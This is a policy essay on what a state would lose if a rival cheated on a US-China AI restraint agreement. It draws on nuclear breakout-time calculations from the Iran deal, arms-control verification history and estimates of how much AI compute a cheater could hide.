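# The cost of being cheated under an AI restraint agreement

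## What it means to be cheated under an AI agreement

A restraint agreement is a deal between states to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It can be a pause, a cap on the computing power that developers may use, or a ceiling on how capable their systems may become. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have no such agreement, though researchers have drafted several. Before signing one, a government would want to know how much it would lose if it stopped and the other side did not.

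Either the United States or China could cheat. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, because they think it could cause human extinction. A government that cares only about the military balance would also need to estimate the harm from being cheated.

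### Compute, algorithms and AI that improves AI

Developers build an AI model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code, and a scoring system rewards good results. Both stages use compute, the computing power of specialised chips, and so does inference, the running of a finished model. The most capable models at any given time are called "frontier" models.

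The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations), while the size of a chip stock is the number of operations it can perform per second. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the research group Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. At half its rated speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand of them, working together without losses, would need a little over a day.

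Capability also grows without new chips, because algorithmic progress (better methods) gets more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a three-year-old model with one twenty-seventh of the original compute. Progress can also come in large steps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving by itself, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

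If AI systems take over the research, these gains could compound, with each better model finding algorithms that produce a still better one. A software intelligence explosion is a rapid loop of this kind that needs no new chips. Scher and colleagues think that AI systems doing AI research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Some company leaders already plan around the possibility. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A cheater would be especially interested in this loop because it might make up for a shortage of chips.

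### What the proposed agreements would forbid

MIRI's draft is the strictest of the current proposals. States would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). The limits on chips and training fit together fairly well. At half speed, 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

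Because algorithms improve, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. States would prohibit work that advances general AI or weakens verification, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. A country could therefore cheat by using a hidden data centre, doing an illegal training run in a declared one, or having a team of researchers do prohibited work with very little hardware.

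The training cap is deliberately low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that anyone can download, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A state could therefore violate the agreement without coming anywhere near a dangerous system.

Under MIRI's draft, chips would survive, mostly to run existing models. That leaves a compute overhang, meaning compute that developers may not use for frontier work but could quickly turn to it if the deal failed. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback. They estimate that if states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

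The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a more permissive agreement. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains how it would work. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side may inspect. Companies continue to train models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human minds and use those systems to work on making AI safe.

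Under Plan A, a violator either keeps chips out of the licensed sites or trains past the ceiling inside them. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, and they calculate that a state cheating with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals. But each time the two governments raise the ceiling, a state that cheats afterward starts closer to the dangerous level.

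Astral Codex Ten describes the arrangement as "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the opening declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential verification systems do not exist yet. This is a fair objection to the word "trustless", but a weaker one to the plan, since arms control has always needed some trust of this kind. For a state estimating its losses, 98.5% is therefore a target for a system still to be built.

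Other proposals concern companies instead of states. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without those details, it is hard to say what would count as cheating.

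One suggested yardstick is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed it. Each lab would adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who considers this much better than a limit on compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to drive a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A perplexity limit would register those gains, which a compute limit would miss.

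Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan had doubts about using perplexity as a basis for limits, because it describes the model after pretraining and leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. Developers could also game the measure, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Under a treaty, a state could likewise comply with a perplexity limit and still use reinforcement learning to build a much more capable system.

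### What is in force between the United States and China

None of these limits binds either government. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Under the official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, saw no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole.

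The two months since then have added little. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

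Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later in November and agreed that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. As of early December 2026, the two countries have not agreed to a compute cap, a capability ceiling or inspections, so either could build as fast as it can without breaking a promise to the other.

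### From violation to dangerous capability

Suppose an agreement comes into force and one party breaks it, perhaps by starting a training run on hidden chips. Some time later, evidence appears, such as an odd pattern of electricity use, a missing shipment, or a defector. The other government debates the evidence and decides to act, with countermeasures that might range from sanctions to sabotage. Meanwhile, the violator is working towards a dangerous capability, such as AI that can automate AI research. The most important factor is whether the countermeasures take effect before the violator reaches that capability.

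Three intervals describe the race between them. Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time a violator needs to get from what the agreement permits to a specified dangerous capability. The detection lag runs from the start of the violation until the other side has evidence it will act on. A satellite image that officials dispute for three months does not stop this clock until they stop disputing it. The response lag runs from that point until countermeasures take effect. The warning margin is what remains:

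warning margin = breakout time − detection lag − response lag

In an invented example, a violator's breakout time is 18 months. The first evidence appears in month 6, the other government accepts it in month 9, and countermeasures take effect five months later. The margin is 18 − 9 − 5 = 4 months. If AI-driven research shortens the breakout time to 12 months and nothing else changes, the margin becomes −2 months, and countermeasures take effect after the violator has the capability. Arms controllers call verification effective when the other side can detect a significant violation in time to deny the violator its benefit, which here requires a margin above zero.

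A state should work out the margin separately for covert projects and open breakouts. A covert project is hidden from the other parties, so it has few chips, and the violator hopes for a long detection lag. In an open breakout, the violator turns its declared facilities to forbidden work and relies on speed. Detection may take only days, but the violator can use most of its national compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for catching covert violations would not prevent overt ones, for which they rely on enforcement.

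### What the cheated state loses

Even with a positive margin, the honest state loses something, because the violator keeps what it learned before the countermeasures took hold. The size of the loss depends on whether it is measured against mutual compliance, where neither state would have passed the limit, or against having no agreement, where both would have raced. The comparison with mutual compliance shows how much damage the cheating did, which helps a government decide how much verification to demand. The comparison with a race matters more when a government is deciding whether to sign at all.

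The lead time a country loses by being cheated can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured against mutual compliance or against a race. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Suppose an agreement would have brought the two countries level, and a cheater is eight months ahead when the other side finds out. If China cheated, the United States would lose eight months against mutual compliance and 14 against a race, in which it would have been six months ahead. If the United States cheated, China would also lose eight months against mutual compliance, but only two against a race, in which it would have been six months behind. The country that is behind therefore has less to lose by signing. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that China might accept Plan A because it is behind and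 would gain from an enforced tie.

Once the cheating is public, the two governments will probably renegotiate, and the one with the better models will have more bargaining power because it can hold out for the terms it wants. If both had complied, they would have negotiated as equals. The honest state also loses from inspections, because it has shown its rival where its chips are and let foreign inspectors in, neither of which it would have done in a race. Friedman warns that a party could exploit such access to collect intelligence.

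The loss of military security is harder to measure in months. Compared with mutual compliance, the honest state's loss is the whole advantage that the cheater's AI gives it in weapons, cyberattack or intelligence, which in the extreme case is decisive. If the comparison is with a race, only the added risk counts, because the honest state might have lost the race too.

The income that a state gives up by complying counts only when being cheated is compared with a race, because the state gives up that income whether or not its partner cheats. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial uses of AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. OpenAI provides a small-scale precedent. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and said, as Constantin reports, that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If the partner does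 cheat, the state loses the income without getting the restraint it was promised in return.

The remaining loss falls on everyone, including the cheater. A rushed secret project has reason to skimp on safety and cannot invite outside scrutiny, and Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Nearly all of this danger would be absent if every party complied, but it could well be smaller than the danger of an open race, which would involve more developers with far more chips and would probably produce dangerous systems sooner. A government that fears the technology more than its rival can therefore accept a higher chance of being cheated than one that fears its rival more.

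## How nuclear breakout time is calculated and where AI differs

The warning margin starts from breakout time, which governments have had the most practice estimating for nuclear weapons, especially in Iran's case. Nuclear "breakout" usually means producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress. To estimate how long this would take, an analyst needs to know how much uranium a bomb requires, how much work it takes to enrich it, how fast the state's machines can do that work, and how much of it the state has already done.

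### How much uranium and how much work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Uranium at 20% or above is called highly enriched uranium (HEU).

Analysts usually take the amount of material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civil nuclear sites. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a bomb. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), or 8 kg of plutonium. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

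The IAEA uses the significant quantity to plan inspections, and the figure allows for losses in manufacturing. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) warns against reading it as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's number. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so member states treat any change as a political matter.

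Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The work depends on the masses of the product, the waste and the feed (the uranium that goes in), and on the share of uranium-235, written x, in each:

SWU = product × V(x of product) + waste × V(x of waste) − feed × V(x of feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V measures how thoroughly the two isotopes are separated. It is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The formula subtracts the separation in the feed from the separation in the product and waste. Making 28 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3%, takes about six tonnes of feed and 5,360 SWU.

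Centrifuges do this work by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall. Each machine separates only a little, so engineers connect many of them in cascades. Iran's first model, the IR-1, performs somewhat less than 1 SWU a year. Dividing the remaining work by the combined output of the machines gives the breakout time:

breakout time = (SWU for one significant quantity − SWU already done on the stockpile) / (centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

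### The 2015 Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, China, Russia and three European powers. The agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges, and could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium.

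If each machine performs 0.9 SWU a year, 5,060 machines perform about 4,550. Starting from natural uranium, they would need 14 months to make one significant quantity. The permitted stockpile saves about 940 SWU, which cuts the time to 11.6 months. American officials said the deal would keep Iran at least a year away.

Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running, thousands more installed but idle, and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. It had enough 3.67% uranium to feed its machines throughout a breakout, and enriching that to a bomb's worth takes only about 1,460 SWU. The 10,000 running centrifuges would have needed just under two months. The official estimate at the time was two to three months.

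| Starting stockpile | 10,000 centrifuges | 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Several tonnes at 3.67% | 1.9 months | 3.8 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 5.9 months | 11.6 months |

Cutting the centrifuges alone would have doubled the breakout time, and cutting the stockpile alone would have tripled it. The negotiators needed both cuts to reach a year. This calculation is simpler than the official ones. It leaves out the centrifuges Iran could have taken out of storage, which would shorten the time, and the delays in rearranging cascades to make weapons-grade material, which would lengthen it.

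The stockpile matters so much because most of the enrichment work comes early. A state that has enriched uranium to 3.67% has done almost three-quarters of the work needed to make it weapons-grade, and at 60% it has done about 99%.

### Estimates since the deal collapsed

Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018, and Iran then stopped carrying out much of it, according to the Congressional Research Service. From July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding the limits. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would probably need less than a week to make enough HEU for one weapon, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. The formula gives a similar answer. Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes about 60 SWU per bomb. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges allowed under the JCPOA could have done that in five days.

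In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. They attacked again on 28 February 2026, and Trump listed preventing an Iranian bomb among the aims, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) records. US intelligence has since put Iran's breakout time at nine to twelve months, according to Particle.news's *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged*. That estimate includes the time needed to build a usable device, so comparing it with "less than a week" does not show that the bombing added most of a year.

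The bigger difficulty is that outsiders no longer know the formula's inputs. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which could be enough for ten bombs. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported on 13 November that the agency had been unable to verify it since the June 2025 bombing. In October the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) called the status of the whole programme unclear. Iran may be many months from a bomb if the uranium is buried under rubble, but it could have the material for one within weeks if it can get at the uranium and has a few hundred working centrifuges.

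### What the figure leaves out

Once a state has enough uranium gas for a bomb, technicians still have to turn it into metal, shape it, and fit it with explosives that compress it evenly. To threaten a distant country, the state also needs a warhead small and tough enough for a missile. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), American estimates cover both the time to produce the uranium and the time to build a device suitable for a test explosion. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that Iran could make the material in less than two weeks and would need several more months to make a weapon.

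A breakout time also doesn't show what a government intends to do. In 2025, Iran was days away from having enough material for a bomb, but US intelligence still judged that it was not building a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The standard calculation also assumes an open breakout, in which the state uses plants that inspectors know about. In a "sneak-out", the state enriches the uranium at a secret plant, much as a covert AI project would use hidden chips. The plant can be small if the uranium is already highly enriched. Starting with 60% enriched uranium, about 830 IR-1 centrifuges could produce enough material for a bomb in a month.

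On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later the agency still "does not know" exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The plant may be empty or destroyed, so an analyst estimating Iran's breakout time has to guess.

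Inspectors have a better record at sites they know about than at hidden ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews decades of treaties and finds that the older IAEA system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Other states discovered each of these programmes, or the governments running them gave up, before any produced a weapon, though some had stayed hidden for years. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq, and Baker knows of no major failure of the system's strongest form. That is encouraging, but Baker counts only a few known attempts at serious violations, and a programme that nobody has found would not appear in the record.

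### How often inspectors need to look

The IAEA sets the frequency of its inspections by asking how quickly a state could turn a given material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA calls this the conversion time. It then tries to detect any diversion within roughly the same period. The usual goals are:

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| HEU or separated plutonium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
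| HEU or plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times pessimistically assume that the violator has already built its conversion plants, practised on substitute metals, and made and tested every non-nuclear part. They also leave out transport and final assembly. But for the most dangerous material, the interval between inspections is longer than the conversion time. A state that diverted HEU metal the day after an inspection could have bomb parts in ten days, nearly three weeks before the inspectors were due back. The agency can also relax its inspection goals for a country where it has concluded that nothing is hidden, as a passage quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains.

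These goals cover only part of the detection lag, because governments may take much longer to agree on what the inspectors found.

### Effective verification

American officials argued through two decades of treaties with the Soviet Union about how good monitoring had to be. In the 1970s, the United States considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. A militarily significant violation is one large enough to undermine the other side's security. The Reagan administration thought this standard was too lax, because it believed that the Soviet Union also broke rules in ways that brought no military gain, and that letting those violations pass would be politically damaging. Its stricter standard, "effective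 verification", covered them too.

In practice the two standards were close. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in an address on 15 December 1987, reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said that if the Soviets went beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States wanted "to detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". He admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile, but argued that they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being seen. Without testing, training and bases, the missiles would have little military value.

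Nitze's wording is less demanding than the version of the standard that requires a response to deny the violator the benefit of cheating. A government that discovers a rival's extra missiles can build more of its own, which restores the balance without taking anything from the cheater. For AI, the equivalent would be racing to catch up, which might not work.

In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman estimated the odds of a cheater being caught. They divided work on a new weapon into research, development, testing, production and deployment, and assumed that the United States had an even chance of noticing each stage after the first. The chance of missing all four would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. A major weapon also took at least ten years, which left plenty of time to react. The calculation treats the stages as independent, though a state that manages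 to hide one may well be good at hiding the next. Even with that flaw, it shows why missile treaties were relatively easy to verify. An AI project has fewer visible stages. If the only ones are acquiring the chips and running them, a cheater facing the same odds at each stage would have a one-in-four chance of escaping notice.

Some critics rejected this approach entirely. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that the Soviets had committed militarily significant violations without being deterred, and cited a new missile and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States had seen the radar and argued for years about how to respond, which was the problem the strategist Fred Iklé had raised in 1961 when he asked what comes after detection. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, held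 that military significance was still the only workable standard, because treating every breach as equally grave worsens the tensions that make treaties fail. On this view, the debate should be about military doctrine, meaning which violations would matter in a war.

For AI, that argument has barely started. No government has said by how much a violator would have to exceed a training cap for the breach to be militarily significant.

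### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The nuclear formula carries over to AI in principle, but real values for its terms are hard to find. The compute needed to train a dangerous model takes the place of the significant quantity, chips replace centrifuges, and the models and methods a state already has are its stockpile. If a dangerous model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten thousand hidden H100s running at half speed would need 3.2 years to train it.

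Experts' estimates of a significant quantity of plutonium differ by a factor of two. Nobody has a defensible estimate of the equivalent threshold for AI, even to within a factor of ten, and governments would first have to agree on which capability they were worried about. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but they have to test an AI model to find out what it can do, and its developer could train it further after the test.

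AI breakout time also falls as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run that would take 3.2 years on the hidden chips today would take about 43 days three years from now. Better bomb designs also need less uranium, but only down to a certain mass, below which the chain reaction dies out. If AI has a comparable minimum for computation, nobody knows what it is. Research restrictions like those in MIRI's draft might slow the decline in breakout time, but they would be hard to police.

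AI progress may also speed itself up, because a better model can help researchers build the next one. Uranium enrichment has no such feedback. Iran's breakout time did shrink faster and faster as it enriched its stockpile, but only because less work remained, and analysts could calculate every step in advance. In AI, a violator with 24 months of work left at its current pace would finish in about 15 months if that pace doubled every year, and in less than 12 if it doubled every six months. The honest state would have to estimate that doubling time from outside, probably without access to the violator's best models.

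Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. AI chips give off nothing distinctive except heat. Iran could also ship most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015 at little economic cost, while the United States and China have large stocks of chips that earn money every day, and neither would send them abroad. Iran had never built a bomb when it accepted limits, whereas the United States and China would already have frontier models running.

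Chips also stay useful after the violation. The uranium in a bomb can be used only once, but the chips that trained a dangerous model can then run thousands of copies of it or train its successor. Nitze's reason for not worrying about a few hidden missiles does not apply to chips, because a hidden data centre needs no test flights or trained troops, and its chips can work at full speed for as long as they stay hidden.

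Turning low-enriched uranium from a declared site into bomb parts takes months, so yearly inspections can be enough. But an operator could switch a declared data centre from running permitted models to training forbidden ones in days or less, without moving any chips. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the machines continuously, or the chips would need built-in limits on what they can do.

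A state's existing AI models are harder to track than its nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors work partly by comparing what went into a plant with what came out, and missing material is evidence of diversion. Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, are a file that can be copied without removing the original, so inspectors would find nothing missing. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The JCPOA tripled Iran's breakout time by removing a stockpile. An AI agreement could require both sides to delete their best models, but neither could prove that it had kept no copy.

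Know-how is a problem in both fields. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes nuclear latency, a country's underlying capacity to build weapons, as a spectrum that includes skills as well as technology. Bombing a plant destroys centrifuges, but the surviving engineers still know how to build more. They still need uranium and years of industrial work, whereas an AI researcher who remembers a better training method can cut the compute needed for training as soon as chips are available.

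The most serious difference is what happens after a violation succeeds. If Iran built ten bombs, it would be far more dangerous to its neighbours, but the bombs would not help it build more, and the United States would still have thousands of its own and could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. A lead in AI could keep growing if the leader's systems improve themselves faster than the other side can catch up, and it might even help the leader find and disable the other side's weapons. Whether a lead would grow this way is disputed, but a state planning for AI cannot count on deterrence to limit the damage if its response comes a month too late, as it could after a nuclear violation. It should therefore want a larger warning margin than the nuclear standard requires.

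### Where AI is easier to monitor

Some of the differences favour the inspectors. Several countries can make the special steel and carbon fibre for centrifuges, and Iran learned to build the machines itself. The supply chain for the most advanced AI chips is much narrower, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest features. It sells only dozens a year, at hundreds of millions of dollars each, so inspectors could keep track of them. China also makes AI chips less efficiently with older equipment, and those factories would need their own monitors. But a chip factory is one of the most complicated industrial plants in the world and takes years to build, so it would be hard to build one in secret.

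Electricity use is an even clearer advantage for verifying an AI agreement. Modern centrifuge plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 270,000 kilowatt-hours. Ten thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw around 14 megawatts and would use that much in 19 hours. Iran's centrifuges are less efficient than modern ones, but a small enrichment plant can still fit inside a mountain and draw no more power than an ordinary factory. A large hidden data centre needs a substantial power supply and must remove heat for as long as it runs.

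Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training could be about as hard as problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation would be considerable, because engineers would need a way to inspect chips without exposing companies' secrets, and governments would need to set up a limited system early, with the authority to expand it when they became worried enough. Baker also assumed that dangerous training would need thousands of specialised chips. If better methods bring that number down into the hundreds, cheating will be easier to hide, since a few hundred chips are easier to divert from a legitimate order and can run on the power supply of an ordinary office building.

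## Estimating how much computing power a cheater could hide

An estimate of how far a cheater could get has to start with how many chips it could hide, because doubling the number can roughly halve the time a training run takes. But a large stock is harder to keep hidden than a small one, so a careful cheater might hide fewer chips than it could.

A state could divert chips before the agreement takes effect and leave them out of its declaration. It could also smuggle in more afterwards, or make its own in an undeclared factory. Since chips wear out, the amount it has at any later date is:

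hidden compute = compute diverted before the deal + compute smuggled or made since − compute lost to wear

Nearly all the published evidence is about chips diverted before a deal.

### The Plan A estimate

The most detailed estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, which worked out how much compute China could keep out of Plan A. It assumes that China starts a year before the deal and runs the diversion well, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. Under those assumptions, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. There is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the share would be higher than 1.4%. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the diversion later.

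The AI Futures Project told a reader that the world in the scenario has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. Of that total, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and the median is 1.5 million, or 0.75%. That total is plausible. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the stock would have to grow a little more than twofold each year. Epoch AI finds that the amount of compute added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

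The planners' better-known figure is that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would be 3 million H100e, twice the median estimate. That is close to the top of the 80% interval, so it is best read as a bad case. Astral Codex Ten treats it as the most a cheater could hide, but the true amount could be above the interval.

The plan also describes a scenario in which China cheats with a covert project of about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the world's compute. This is within the interval but only a third of the median, so anyone who treats the scenario as the central estimate will underestimate the size of a covert project.

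It also matters whose chips the percentage refers to. Astral Codex Ten switches between 1.5% of the world's chips and 1.5% of China's. China had about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If it still had 9% in 2029, 1.5% of its stock would be about 270,000 H100e, less than a tenth of the 3 million above. To hide the median 1.5 million, China would have to conceal about 8% of its stock.

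Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan, and they say their uncertainty is still substantial.

### What outsiders can trace today

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, use a different method to reach a rough upper limit in *How to Catch a GPU*. They start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million H100e worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

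A million H100e is about 5% of the 2025 stock, more than three times the share that Plan A estimates would be missed. The comparison is a little unfair, because Koopmanschap and Barten had only public information, while the two governments would have sales records, declarations and inspectors. But it shows how much of the 98.5% depends on cooperation that does not exist yet.

Their limit could also be too low, because it treats a chip as accounted for once its owner is known. A government that meant to cheat could tell a known owner to leave some chips out of its declaration. A chip's owner can also be known when its location is not. The facilities in Epoch's public catalogue of large data centres house only 15% of the world's stock. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia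 processors by late 2025, but Nvidia could find equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 with a known owner but no known location.

Counting data centres would miss even more. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that inspectors should track the chips themselves from the factory onwards, because clusters of about 5,000 chips in different places can work together on one training run. They think a state could probably hide each such cluster if it had the chips. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on moving chips into monitored sites. They consider this feasible for most of the world's stock and say that sites with more than 100,000 H100e are hard to hide, but they describe proving that a country has no secret project on undeclared chips as a "significant challenge".

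### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has banned the export of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been getting around the ban. Their record is the best available test of the Plan A estimate. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that they had smuggled between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. It is also about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

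Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains, using indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025. The total was about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases made up almost nine-tenths of that, one involving Megaspeed and the other servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of a Supermicro cofounder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham firm. Fortune (2026) reported that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have not named Supermicro itself in the case.

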